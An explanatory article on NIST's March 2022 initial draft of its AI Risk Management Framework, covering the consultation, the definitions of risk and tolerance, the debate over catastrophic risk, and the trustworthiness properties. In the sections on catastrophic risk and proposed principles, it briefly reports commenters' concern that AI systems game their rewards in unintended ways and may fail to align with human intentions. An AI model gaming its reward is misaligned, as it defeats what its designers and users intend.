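# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: the initial draft of March 2022

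## Where the March 2022 draft came from and how NIST consulted on it

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide for organizations that build, buy or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, released the initial draft on March 17, 2022, a second draft on August 18, 2022, and the finished version 1.0 on January 26, 2023. The March draft was the first draft of the framework that outsiders could critique, although NIST had not yet written one of its three parts.

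Congress founded NIST in 1901, when American industry had worse measurement infrastructure than its British and German rivals, according to a notice from the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI (2022). The agency is still primarily a measurement laboratory and has no regulatory power. It writes guidelines and helps develop standards that companies can choose to follow. NIST had already produced voluntary frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy, and it used both as models for its AI framework.

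### What Congress asked for

The mandate comes from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021 as part of that year's defense authorization act. Under the provision as it now stands in the U.S. Code, NIST's director "shall work to develop, and periodically update" a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI systems, "not later than 2 years after January 1, 2021". The director must do this together with other public and private organizations, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. Congress set six requirements for the content. The framework shall:

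1. identify and provide standards, guidelines, best practices and procedures for developing trustworthy AI, for assessing its trustworthiness and for mitigating its risks;
2. establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, twelve of which Congress named, from explainability and safety to bias and ethics;
3. provide case studies of organizations putting the framework into practice;
4. align with international standards "as appropriate";
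5. incorporate industry best practices and voluntary consensus standards, meaning standards that interested parties agree on among themselves;
6. not require anyone to use specific technology products or services.

So NIST had no choice about making the framework voluntary. The deadline was loose, because NIST only had to "work to develop" a framework by January 1, 2023. Version 1.0 came out 25 days later, and NIST had already been aiming for "early 2023" in December 2021. The March draft did not meet the third requirement, because it contained no case studies. In August, NIST listed case studies among the contributions that outsiders might "eventually" make to an online resource center.

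### From the request for information to the draft

NIST opened the process on July 29, 2021 with a request for information, a formal notice inviting the public to comment before an agency has written anything. In the notice, published in the Federal Register (2021), NIST acknowledged that defining trustworthiness in testable ways "remains a work in progress". It asked what organizations found hardest about managing AI risks, how they defined the properties of trustworthy AI, which existing standards and tools they used, and how legal reporting requirements affected all of this. NIST defined "managing" a risk as identifying, assessing, responding to and communicating it, and "responding" could mean avoiding, mitigating, sharing, transferring or accepting the risk.

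The public initially had three weeks to respond, until August 19. On August 24, a second notice announced an extension to September 15 (NIST, 2021). NIST received 106 responses and published an analysis of them, along with a draft taxonomy of AI risks, in time for its first workshop on October 19–21, 2021. More than 800 people joined on the opening day (NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework Workshop Attracts 800+*, 2021).

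NIST next published an eight-page outline, the *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), dated December 13. Its proposed structure was closely modeled on NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks. A "Core" would list the outcomes and activities of risk management under four functions (Map, Measure, Manage and Govern). "Profiles" would apply the Core to particular uses or organizations, and "Implementation Tiers" would help an organization judge whether its processes and resources were sufficient. Much of this was still unfinished, and the Core table's column for detailed subcategories was blank. The paper also had a short passage on catastrophic risks and the alignment of advanced AI. NIST asked whether the approach was "generally on the right track" and took feedback until January 25, 2022, about seven weeks before it released the draft.

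The list of attributes that the framework was supposed to have changed little during the consultation. In July 2021 NIST wanted a framework that was risk-based, focused on outcomes, non-prescriptive, written in plain language, neutral between legal regimes and open to regular revision. The March 2022 draft kept all of these, though the list had grown from eight items to ten. "Cost-effective" had become "resource efficient", and in August NIST had added "pro-innovation". Any commenter in spring 2022 who wanted fixed requirements instead of a catalog of options was therefore objecting to a choice that NIST had announced before it received its first comment.

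NIST released the draft in the same week as a companion study, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, which it numbered Special Publication 1270. The American National Standards Institute, ANSI (2022), reported that NIST had revised the study after public comments on a version from the previous summer. Special Publication 1270 argues that bias in AI comes from human judgment and institutional habits as well as from training data and machine learning processes. In NIST's announcement of both documents, Elham Tabassi, who coordinated the agency's AI work, said that NIST had written the draft knowing "how much there is to be learned" about the benefits and risks of AI.

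### The plan of the draft and the questions to readers

The initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) is about twenty pages long and has three parts. Part 1, "Motivation", covers the framework's purpose, scope and audience, how NIST understands risk, and which properties make an AI system trustworthy. Part 2 contains the Core, which divides four functions into categories and subcategories, and brief passages on profiles and on evaluating whether the framework works. NIST planned Part 3 as a practice guide with examples and marked it "yet to be developed". NIST dropped the concept paper's Implementation Tiers but offered to restore them if readers thought them useful.

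NIST warned in a box on the first page that the framework is "neither a checklist" nor something to use for certifying an AI system. Adopting it also does not replace an organization's own judgment about whether to build or deploy a system. A company that followed the entire draft therefore could not properly present its product as NIST-approved, and a customer could not treat the framework as a test that the product had passed. In the August overview, NIST kept the line about checklists, dropped the one about certification, and added that the framework "is not a compliance mechanism".

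NIST put nine questions to readers, the last of which was "Others?". The first three were whether the framework covered AI risks at the right level of detail for different uses, whether it was flexible enough to last as technology and standards changed, and whether it helped organizations decide how to understand, communicate and manage risk. The fourth was whether the functions, categories and subcategories were complete and clear. The next two were about how the framework fit with general risk management practice and with the AI standards under development at the engineering association IEEE and at SC 42, the joint AI committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. NIST then asked what was missing, and whether the "soon to be published" companion document on practices was useful. Readers could not answer that last question by the April 29 deadline, because the companion, renamed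 the Playbook, first appeared in August, and then only for two of the four functions.

### The workshop of March 29–31

Twelve days after the release, NIST held its second workshop, which was online and recorded. It scheduled eight panels on the draft over the first two days and five on bias on the third (NIST, 2022). Alondra Nelson, who then headed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, opened the event and urged NIST to move from principles to practices.

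The panels on the draft followed its structure. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, discussed the framing of risk with an academic and representatives of carmakers and the software industry. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic sat on the panel about Measure with a philosopher and an official from the Pentagon's AI center. All three panelists on Govern, which covers an organization's internal policies and culture, came from large companies: Microsoft, the bank Wells Fargo and the consultancy Accenture. Two further panels had an international focus, with speakers from Nigeria, Japan, Germany and Australia, and Karine Perset of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that had written its own AI principles.

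University researchers were much more prominent on the third day, when they made up seven of the thirteen panelists. Topics that day included bias in healthcare, the choice of datasets, and whether putting a human "in the loop" helps. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithm auditing firm, spoke about testing. Many of the academic critics of AI systems therefore spoke about bias, while companies and trade groups had a larger share of the sessions on the draft text.

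Two accounts by outsiders agree that the need for a common language came up most. The law firm Wiley, in *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), listed it first among its key points and noted that participants found it hard to define even "risk" and "AI". Participants also discussed who the framework was for, how it should connect to the many existing standards, and the need to manage risk continuously through a system's life. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2022), a Washington think tank that took part, called common language and definitions "a recurring concern". One panelist argued that organizations need a complete taxonomy to work with each other and to explain risks to consumers. Congress had asked for common definitions in the second of its six requirements, but the draft had not yet provided them to the participants' satisfaction.

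### The written comments and what NIST did with them

NIST's page of written responses, *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), has 90 entries. There are slightly fewer separate commenters, because the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery appears twice under different names. Many of the entries are from companies and their associations, including Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Workday, the US Chamber of Commerce, and trade groups for carmakers, health insurers, wireless carriers and record labels. Government commenters included the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and Germany's federal office for information security.

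A smaller number came from people who study severe risks from advanced AI or the policy around it, including the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a group of researchers affiliated with UC Berkeley. About two dozen entries give only a person's name, and two are anonymous. Anthropic is not on the list, although Clark had spoken at the workshop.

No civil rights organization or labor union appears under its own name either. This is a gap because the framework's concept paper had named people who experience harm from AI as a "key motivating factor". Some of these groups may have reached NIST by other routes, and researchers who work on discrimination spoke on the third day of the workshop, but the written record on the March text leans toward those who make and sell AI systems.

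The remaining steps followed the timetable on the draft's cover. NIST released a second draft in August, took comments on it until September 29, and held a third workshop on October 18–19. When it released version 1.0, NIST (2023) counted about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organizations across all drafts. Responses to the March draft made up less than a quarter of that total.

NIST gave only general accounts of how it used the comments. It wrote in the second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) that the text "reflects and incorporates the constructive feedback received", and on the public engagement page of its *AI Risk Management Framework* website that it had "considered all suggestions". A spokesperson was a little more specific in FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* (2022), listing clearer outcomes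 in the Core, an audience section tied to the OECD's work, and an explanation of how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software. None of these statements links a particular change to a particular comment. NIST's timeline, *AI RMF Development* (2021), lists a summary of the responses to the 2021 request for information but none for the March draft.

As the audience section illustrates, a match between an objection to the March text and a revision in the second draft does not show that the objection caused the revision. In March NIST had named four groups: those who commission, build or buy AI systems; "operators and evaluators"; external bodies such as standards organizations and advocacy groups; and the general public. In its annotated copy of the draft, the consulting company Avanade objected to grouping operators with evaluators. Its reviewer pointed out that with facial recognition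 or surveillance tools, the risk may lie in how someone operates the system, which puts the operator in a very different position from an auditor. In August NIST replaced the four groups with the OECD's concept of "AI actors", people and organizations with an active role in a system's life cycle. Avanade's comment may have contributed to the change, but participants at the workshop had also debated the audience, and an OECD official had been on one of the panels.

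## How the draft defined AI, risk and acceptable risk

### Which systems counted as AI

In the March draft, NIST defined artificial intelligence as "algorithmic processes that learn from data in an automated or semi-automated manner". This is close to a definition of machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns rules from examples. It leaves out the older kind of AI, in which people write the rules by hand. In a comment on the draft, Michael Boyle asked NIST whether rule-based systems also qualified.

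In August NIST adapted a new definition from the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI and from ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology. The new definition left out learning and described an AI system as "an engineered or machine-based system" that pursues objectives set by humans and generates outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that influence a real or virtual environment.

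Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a program that its loan officers wrote. The program rejects anyone who earns under $25,000 a year or has missed three payments in the past two years, and approves everyone else. Because it has learned nothing from data, it is not AI under the March definition, and the bank could leave it out of its AI risk management even if the rules rejected one group of applicants far more often than others. It is AI under the August definition because it makes decisions about real people to meet an objective the bank chose.

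Read literally, the new definition also covers much ordinary software, perhaps even a thermostat. Some companies had wanted NIST to adopt a narrower scope. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, argued in its *Response to National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)* (2022) that covering every AI system would be burdensome and that organizations should decide which of their systems to include.

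Much of the August draft still assumed that AI systems learn. A new appendix on how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software is the clearest example. In March NIST had called its draft an "initial attempt" to describe these differences, but readers found little description of them. Boyle suggested replacing "AI" with "heavy equipment" or "volatile chemicals" throughout, and predicted that most of the document would still apply. Mehdi Dadfarnia, another commenter, advised NIST to explain how the risks of AI differ from those of other technologies and what this means for existing risk management methods.

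In the appendix NIST listed risks that are new or greater with AI:

- Developers treat training data as the truth, although the data may misrepresent the setting in which the system will work. NIST called this the "oracle problem".
- Data can go stale or lose its connection to the context it came from.
- Changes during training, deliberate or accidental, can fundamentally alter how a system performs.
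- Large pre-trained models, which developers reuse for many purposes, can have emergent properties whose failures are harder to predict.
- Standards for testing AI software are underdeveloped, and the computing that AI requires affects the environment.

NIST added that existing privacy and security frameworks cannot adequately manage bias or fully address attacks such as model extraction. It also warned against assuming that AI systems work well in all settings. Few of these points apply to the bank's hand-written rules. NIST had brought programs like the bank's into the framework, but the appendix is mostly about systems that the March definition already covered.

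### Risk, impact and harm

In March NIST defined risk as a measure of how far a possible event would negatively influence an "entity", such as a person, a community, an organization or a system. Risk typically depends on how bad the impact would be and how likely the event is. NIST gave no formula for combining the two, but a common method is to multiply them. If one medical tool has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming 5,000 patients and another has a 1 in 10 chance of harming 50, the expected harm is five patients in both cases. A hospital might still treat the two tools very differently. The dispute over catastrophic risk was largely about cases like the first tool, where the harm is unlikely but large.

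NIST then cited international standards to say that some risks are positive, which cannot be true if risk means being negatively influenced. Dadfarnia called the two statements incompatible, though neither was necessarily wrong on its own. He also thought that risk should depend on a third factor, how much is known about the event. Boyle considered positive risk an academic idea that "just added unnecessary confusion". The Information Technology Industry Council welcomed the wider meaning but suggested that NIST could use the word "opportunity" instead.

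In its *Response to NIST on Draft Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management Framework* (2022), the Bipartisan Policy Center also pointed out that trustworthiness and risk cannot be inversely related, as NIST had written, if some risks are good. The center asked NIST to define "impact" separately and explain how it relates to "risk", and to define "harm" clearly with specific examples.

In August NIST renamed the passage "Understanding Risk, Impacts, and Harms" and revised its definitions. Risk in general combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences, or impacts, which can be positive, negative or both. For a negative event, risk depends on the magnitude of the harm and its likelihood. This resolved the contradiction and gave "impact" a meaning, but "harm" was still unclear. NIST used "negative impact or harm" as if the two were the same, but soon afterwards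 wrote that it can be hard to tell how far a negative impact "is related to actual harms". UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) also noted that NIST still sometimes wrote "impact" when it seemed to mean "risk".

In both drafts, NIST gave examples of harm in a figure that grouped them into harm to people, to organizations and to systems. "System" here meant something like the financial system or a global supply chain. Schuett and Anderljung (2022), writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit based in Oxford, worried in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* that some organizations would take it to mean the AI system. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), all affiliated with UC Berkeley, could not tell where to put the emissions from training a model or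 the harms to society that arise when several systems interact. They asked for a fourth column, "Harms to society or the environment", or at least a clarification.

In August NIST clarified the framework by adding environmental harms to the examples under "harm to a system" and writing that society, the environment and the planet can all experience harm. Avanade had raised a different objection in its notes on the March draft. Its reviewer thought that NIST should treat the energy use and mining that AI requires as known costs instead of risks, because they are certain to do damage. NIST defines risk partly by likelihood, which is irrelevant when an event is certain, so the objection follows from its own definition. NIST nevertheless listed the environmental effects of computing among the risks in its August appendix.

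### Why AI risk is hard to measure

The March draft lists several problems with estimating the impact and likelihood of a risk. Organizations cannot measure a poorly defined risk well. Data or software from another company may hide part of the risk. A system can harm some demographic groups more than others, which an average would conceal. Measurements taken early in a system's life may differ from later ones, and some risks are latent at first. Finally, a system may be inscrutable because its workings are opaque, its developers documented too little, or its behavior is inherently uncertain.

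In August NIST added that laboratory results may not match what happens in the real world. It also explained the problem with outside suppliers more precisely. The company that builds a system and the company that uses it may rely on different metrics, or the builder may not disclose its metrics. Avanade's reviewer considered this a minor difficulty and found it odd that NIST put it so near the start.

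The Information Technology Industry Council asked NIST to say that a risk an organization cannot measure is not automatically high, and that missing data does not justify halting all use or development of a technology. This is reasonable, but missing data does not show that a system is safe either. NIST left the point out of the August draft's section on measurement. It included a neutral form in version 1.0, writing that an inability to measure AI risks does not imply that a system's risk is either high or low.

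### From thresholds to tolerance

After estimating a risk, an organization has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The March draft addressed this decision with risk thresholds, which are levels that trigger a response when a measurement crosses them. Thresholds could involve technical factors, such as error rates, and human values, such as social norms about transparency.

NIST declined to set risk thresholds, reasoning that the acceptable level of risk depends on context and use. Organizations, industries, communities or regulators should therefore, in its view, set thresholds through their own policies and norms. NIST conceded that where thresholds remain unresolved, a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce strongly agreed that organizations should define their own thresholds in *C TEC RFI RMF Initial Draft* (2022).

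NIST acknowledged that some risks are unacceptable, and wrote that the question in such cases is whether anyone should design, develop or deploy the system "at all". Schuett and Anderljung asked NIST to keep this passage because they feared that organizations would deploy unsafe systems after spending heavily on them. Barrett and colleagues also wanted NIST to keep it, and to more clearly discourage systems that pose unacceptable risks to rights, values or safety.

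The draft was less precise about thresholds. NIST wrote that people sometimes call them "Key Risk Indicators", and elsewhere used "tolerance" as a synonym. Avanade's reviewer objected to equating thresholds with indicators, giving the example of a customer service chatbot that risks angering a customer. One indicator of this risk is the number of customers who ask for a human each day. The threshold might be 20, at which point a manager might launch a review.

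Suppose that 8 customers ask for a human on Monday, 13 on Tuesday, 17 on Wednesday and 22 on Thursday. The daily count is the indicator, and a manager can see trouble coming as it rises. With a threshold of 20, the company does not have to respond until Thursday. If the manager later decides that 20 was too lax and lowers the threshold to 10, the indicator is still the daily count. A company that followed the March wording could easily collect the count and believe that it had set a threshold, although nobody had decided when to act.

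The third concept, risk tolerance, is how much customer anger the company will accept in return for the chatbot's benefits. This tolerance is a judgment about what matters to the company. The company presumably had it in mind when it set the threshold at 20, which expresses the judgment as a number.

In August NIST replaced the section on thresholds with one on risk tolerance, which it defined as an organization's or stakeholder's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. It also dropped the reference to Key Risk Indicators. This removed the error that Avanade had pointed out, but NIST did not explain how indicators, thresholds and tolerance relate to one another. The chatbot's owner could use the August section to think about how many angry customers to tolerate, but the section does not call for setting the number at which somebody must act.

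Several commenters had asked for more help in making these decisions. Barrett and colleagues wanted example thresholds, perhaps based on the uses that the draft EU AI Act would ban. The Bipartisan Policy Center noted that NIST had given no criteria for when a risk is too harmful to a person or to society. It contrasted this with the EU's approach but did not endorse either. The Information Technology Industry Council did not want NIST to label particular uses as high-risk, but it too asked for criteria to help organizations determine the level themselves. The August section contains no such examples or criteria. NIST wrote only that organizations could use the framework to "define reasonable risk tolerance" and document how they manage risk. Avanade's reviewer again asked for simple guidance on how to establish a tolerance.

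### The dispute over catastrophic risk

The commenters who studied advanced AI were most concerned that the draft left out points NIST had made in its concept paper of December 2021. In that paper, NIST had discussed effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact", advised organizations to manage the combined risk from unlikely events with severe consequences, and mentioned "the need to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably do what humans intend.

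NIST almost certainly took this passage from a comment, the Future of Life Institute's 2021 *Response to the request for Information*, which has nearly the same words in the same order. The institute also wrote of "existential" risks and "general" AI systems, but NIST used neither term. The institute explained how unlikely harms add up. For example, if a recommendation algorithm radicalizes 0.1 percent of its users, most people will notice nothing, but on a platform with 100 million users this would be 100,000 people.

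The March draft had no clear equivalent. NIST mentioned large-scale harm to the financial system, and wrote confusingly that some risks may be improbable in the near future yet carry "a high likelihood for adverse impacts". It also wrote that the framework was meant to respond to new risks instead of listing all known risks in advance. Barrett and colleagues replied that adapting as one goes is inadequate when the effects of an already identified hazard would be catastrophic and irreversible. In August, NIST removed the phrase about not listing known risks.

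Barrett and colleagues asked NIST to restore or adapt the passage from the concept paper. Their main reason was the rise of general-purpose models such as GPT-3, which many industries can use at once. Such models can develop unexpected capabilities, and a weakness in one of them could cause failures in several high-stakes fields at the same time. They also cited a precedent in NIST's guide to risk assessment, Special Publication 800-30, which already had a rating for "catastrophic" effects.

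Schuett and Anderljung made the same request and put catastrophic risk first among their recommendations. They argued that the potential impact deserves attention even if the likelihood is low, and asked NIST to produce or commission guidance on assessing such risks. They were less certain about systemic risks from general-purpose models. Poor security in one model could affect the many products built on it, but they did not know how large such risks already were or how far risk management could address them.

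In its comments on the March draft, the Future of Life Institute also asked NIST to restore the idea, and to describe a class of risks so harmful that they call for significant extra safety measures or even a full or partial ban. It wanted clear guidance on when to stop developing a system, and it asked that organizations not offset a system's risks against its benefits. It was also concerned that unlikely events become more likely over longer periods. An accident with a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year has about a 26 percent chance of happening at least once in 30 years.

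OpenAI's *Comments on the March 17, 2022 Initial Draft* were narrower. The company warned that risks from alignment failures "could be substantial" as systems become more powerful. It asked NIST to make alignment a guiding principle, but not to restore the passage on catastrophic risk.

An anonymous commenter, in *Comments on NIST AI Risk Management Framework Initial Draft Paper* (2022), wanted NIST to make low-probability, high-impact risks a critical element of the framework, arguing that the COVID-19 pandemic had shown that unlikely disasters hit disadvantaged communities hardest. Chaudhari (2022), in *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*, argued that the wording of a voluntary document matters because courts or insurers might expect developers to show that they had used it.

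The two main industry groups leaned the other way, although neither objected directly to mentioning catastrophe. The Information Technology Industry Council's warning against halting a technology for lack of data matters here because data on unprecedented disasters is scarce by nature. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged NIST not to make policy judgments, and to say that a customer who turns a general-purpose tool into a high-risk system is responsible for meeting the requirements for such systems. That position is hard to reconcile with the concern about shared weaknesses. A customer can test its own product, but it usually has little ability to repair a flaw in the underlying model and cannot see whether hundreds of other products have the same flaw.

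Another objection is that attention to speculative disasters draws effort away from people AI already harms. Civil society groups made a version of this objection in a 2024 letter to the Commerce Secretary about NIST's later AI Safety Institute. According to Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024), the signatories insisted that work on theoretical risks has to begin with present harms.

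### The August answer

NIST did not restore the passage from the concept paper to its section on risk. In the introduction to the August draft, it acknowledged that AI's effects can be long-term, low-probability, systemic or high-impact. It went much further in the section on tolerance, adding that in "some cases" where a system presents the highest risk, because negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present", work on the system and its deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently mitigated".

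This went beyond the concept paper, which had told organizations to consider catastrophic risks but had not told them to stop because of those risks. It also provided part of the guidance on stopping that the Future of Life Institute had asked for. The sentence makes severe present harm as good a reason to stop as catastrophic risk.

NIST did less to meet the requests for guidance on unlikely disasters. It did not define "catastrophic" or make clear when a catastrophic risk is "present". A system already failing in a power plant would surely count, but it is unclear whether a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster would. The concept paper had been about this kind of case. The organization decides which of its risks are highest, and nothing compels it to stop. NIST also left the alignment of advanced AI out of its discussion of risk, and mentioned large pre-trained models in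 the appendix without settling who is responsible for their flaws.

The researchers at UC Berkeley nevertheless asked NIST in September to keep the sentence. Amazon Web Services proposed adding to the same section that extensive measurement may not be worth its cost for low-risk uses, but it did not ask NIST to remove the instruction to stop. Version 1.0 kept the sentence with small changes. It referred to "unacceptable negative risk levels" instead of the highest risk, and it required organizations to sufficiently "manage" the risks before resuming, rather than "mitigate" them as in the August draft.

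## How the draft classified the properties of trustworthy AI

In the March draft, NIST named twelve properties to consider when looking for risks in an AI system. It sorted them into three classes according to who controls each property and how to judge whether a system has it.

### The three classes

Technical characteristics are those that designers and developers control directly and can measure with standard tests. NIST named four:

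- Accuracy is how well a model captures a relationship that exists in its training data.
- Reliability is whether a model consistently gives the same results, within acceptable statistical error.
- Robustness is low sensitivity to factors that nobody controls. A robust model keeps working, though perhaps less well, when some of its components are faulty.
- Resilience, or machine learning security, is the ability to withstand attacks and unexpected changes in a model's environment or use.

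Socio-technical characteristics concern how people use and perceive a system. NIST wrote that no automated process can measure them yet, so people have to choose the metrics and thresholds. There are five:

- Explainability is a description of how a model produces its predictions.
- Interpretability is whether a user can tell what an output means, given the system's purpose.
- Privacy is the set of norms and practices that protect values such as autonomy and dignity, including people's control over their bodies, data and reputations.
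- Safety is the absence, or at least the minimization, of failures and conditions that make a system dangerous.
- Managing bias means dealing with bias from institutions, from data and algorithms, and from human judgment, the three sources in NIST's companion study.

Guiding principles are broader social norms. NIST saw no objective standard for ethical values, but thought that organizations could turn a principle into policy and the policy into specific requirements, some of them numerical. It chose three:

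- Fairness covers equality and equity, and requires at least the absence of harmful bias.
- Accountability means that people and organizations answer for a system's outcomes, especially the bad ones.
- Transparency is how much information users can get about a system, from its training data to who decided to deploy it.

### Two pairs that are easy to confuse

Suppose a bank trains a neural network on its loan officers' past decisions, and the network gives an applicant a score of 0.37. An explanation covers how the score came about. For example, two missed payments may have lowered it and a long employment history may have raised it. An interpretation covers what the score means, which here is roughly the chance that a loan officer would have approved the loan, because the network was trained on officers' decisions. An employee could know exactly which inputs produced the score and still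 misinterpret it as a 37 percent chance of repayment.

NIST's distinction is useful, but others use the words differently. Google pointed out in its *Request for Information* (2022) that "interpretability" in industry usually refers to technical methods for understanding how a model connects inputs to outputs, which is close to what NIST called explainability. Dadfarnia cited research in which an explainable system is an opaque model with a second, approximate model to explain it. In that research, an interpretable system obeys constraints from its field that make it easier to understand, such as a rule that a higher income never lowers a credit score. *Comments of Microsoft Corporation* (2022) proposed merging the two terms because people use them interchangeably.

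In August, NIST paired the terms but kept separate definitions. It also advised organizations to address interpretability by describing "why an AI system made a particular prediction or recommendation". In the bank example, the reason would again be the missed payments, so the advice blurred the distinction between the terms.

Robustness and resilience are harder to separate. NIST distinguished them by saying that resilience also covers "unexpected or adversarial use of the model or data". A robust model still gives a sensible score if an applicant leaves a field blank or mistypes a salary. The bank needs resilience if a fraud ring submits hundreds of fake applications to learn which answers win approval.

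NIST counted errors on new datasets under robustness and unexpected changes in the environment under resilience. A bank that expands into a new state needs both. NIST even wrote of "robustness to adversarial attack" when introducing the technical class. Barrett and colleagues found the difference between the two properties unclear and asked for guidance on the overlaps.

### An accurate but opaque loan model

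Suppose the bank's network matches the officers' decisions in 920 of 1,000 test applications. A decision tree, which an employee can follow line by line, matches them in 880.

By the March definitions, the network would be accurate and reliable even if the officers used to turn down people from one ZIP code and it learned to do the same, because the pattern exists in the training data and the network repeats it consistently. Avanade's reviewer used a similar example when asking NIST to define bias, and called such a pattern a known flaw that needs fixing, but not a risk, at least not to the lender. That view is too narrow, because NIST counted individuals among the entities at risk and the lender could face discrimination claims.

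Because the network is opaque, this pattern is hard to find. It is also hard to give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision, which US law entitles them to. Transparency alone would not help much, because most people would still not understand the network's decisions even if the bank published its structure and training data.

The bank could keep the network and add an explanation tool, but NIST warned that explanation methods can be inconsistent or unfaithful to the model. It could instead switch to the decision tree and accept 40 more disagreements per 1,000 applications. Google warned that simpler models are often less accurate, can be less resilient, and can worsen unfair bias when their assumptions do not hold for every demographic group.

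NIST called "accurate but opaque and uninterpretable systems" undesirable, as well as secure but unfair systems and inaccurate systems that are fair, secure and transparent. It expected tradeoffs, but did not rank the properties or offer a method for weighing them. BSA, a software trade group, compared the draft with its own framework on bias, which has a more definite rule that companies should avoid inscrutable models where both the risk and the potential impact of bias are high. Lending probably meets both conditions. Google wanted organizations to have the flexibility to strike their own balance and guidance on how to do it.

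In August NIST added that a decision to deploy should be based on an assessment of the characteristics in context and of the system's risks, costs and benefits, with input from a broad set of stakeholders. Even with this guidance, the bank would have to choose between its two models itself.

### Objections to the three classes

Barrett and colleagues called the split between technical and socio-technical characteristics "problematic". They argued that all three classes are socio-technical, because someone has to choose metrics and thresholds for every property. NIST itself described the choice of an acceptable level of accuracy as "highly context-dependent", which supports their argument. A 92 percent agreement rate might be fine for small credit cards and poor for mortgages. Dadfarnia noted that some socio-technical properties were also becoming more technical, as researchers developed automated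 metrics for them.

Several companies agreed. Google gave the example of security, which the draft classed as a technical characteristic but which often depends on how a customer deploys a system and how users behave. Microsoft was more concerned that a developer might think only the technical risks were its job, while a deployer might ignore accuracy because NIST had put it under the designers' control. In the bank's case, employees may override the network's scores or follow them blindly, so what matters to applicants is how accurate the employee and the network are together. Microsoft asked for a single, shorter list that applied to everyone.

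The Information Technology Industry Council also doubted that the three classes served much purpose. NIST barely used them in the rest of the framework, apart from a brief instruction to consider all three.

*Comments on NIST Initial Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2022), whose writers were affiliated with the Urban Institute but spoke for themselves, called the scheme "a welcome addition". But the critics had the better case. The classes were supposed to show who was responsible for a property and whether measuring it required human judgment, and they did not reliably show either.

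Avanade's reviewer disputed another premise, that trustworthiness and risk are "inversely related". The reviewer argued that an organization can increase trust just by communicating better, and that riskier systems such as driverless cars should have to be more trustworthy. Neither point quite refutes NIST. Better communication may make people trust a car more without making it more trustworthy. A driverless car does need to be more trustworthy than a music recommender, but better brakes still reduce its risk. NIST did not need such a strong claim, though, and in August it dropped the phrase and wrote only that making AI more trustworthy can help reduce risks.

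### Properties that commenters wanted to add

Barrett and colleagues asked why NIST had chosen only three guiding principles, and pointed out that EU principles also included human oversight and environmental and societal well-being. The draft's overview listed NIST's three principles as accountability, fairness and equity, but later in the draft transparency replaced equity. Schuett and Anderljung wrote that the selection "seems arbitrary" and proposed two additions.

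One was a socio-technical characteristic called "Misuse/Abuse". They defined both as intentional, with misuse coming from an authorized user and abuse from an unauthorized one. Their examples were language models that write fake news and drug discovery systems that identify new toxins. They thought NIST's passing reference to adversarial use would not make organizations think hard enough about such cases.

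The other proposal was a guiding principle, "Alignment with Human Values and Intentions", which OpenAI also recommended. Schuett and Anderljung argued that AI systems frequently find ways to maximize their reward that their designers did not intend. They expected organizations to find it easier to align systems with users' or operators' intentions than with human values. The two proposals complement each other, because a language model that perfectly follows its user's intentions will write fake news if the user wants it.

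OpenResearch's *Feedback on the Initial Draft of the AI Risk Management Framework* proposed equity as a socio-technical characteristic. The nonprofit lab was mainly concerned with AI's economic effects, and cited research on how AI could increase wage inequality, widen the gap between countries and leave some people without access to the best tools. NIST's definition of fairness already mentioned equity, but in connection with bias and discrimination. A loan model could treat every applicant fairly and still put half the bank's loan officers out of work.

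Industry's requests were smaller. In *IBM Response to NIST RFI*, Padilla (2022) asked that transparency cover whether users are interacting with AI and how the output of those interactions will be used. The Information Technology Industry Council wanted documentation included among the technical characteristics.

### The single list of August

In the August draft, NIST replaced the three classes with one list of seven characteristics. A trustworthy system was now safe, valid and reliable, secure and resilient, explainable and interpretable, transparent and accountable, "privacy-enhanced", and fair, with its bias managed. NIST had previously said that people must choose the metrics and thresholds for some characteristics, and it now said this of all of them, as Barrett and colleagues had suggested.

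NIST borrowed or adapted five definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international vocabulary of trustworthiness. They cover safety, accuracy, reliability, robustness and resilience, the last four of which had made up the technical class. Fairness, transparency, accountability, explainability, interpretability and privacy had no such definition. So the properties that engineers can most easily test still had the firmest definitions, even after NIST dropped the classes.

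Some of the new definitions would change how the bank's network is judged. Accuracy became closeness to the true values, or to "values accepted as being true", so the bank has to decide whether to measure the network against what its officers decided or whether the borrowers repaid. Reliability became the ability to perform as required without failure for a given time under given conditions, so consistently repeating the officers' mistakes is no longer enough to make the network reliable. The definition of safety now covered psychological harm, which Avanade's reviewer had found missing in March.

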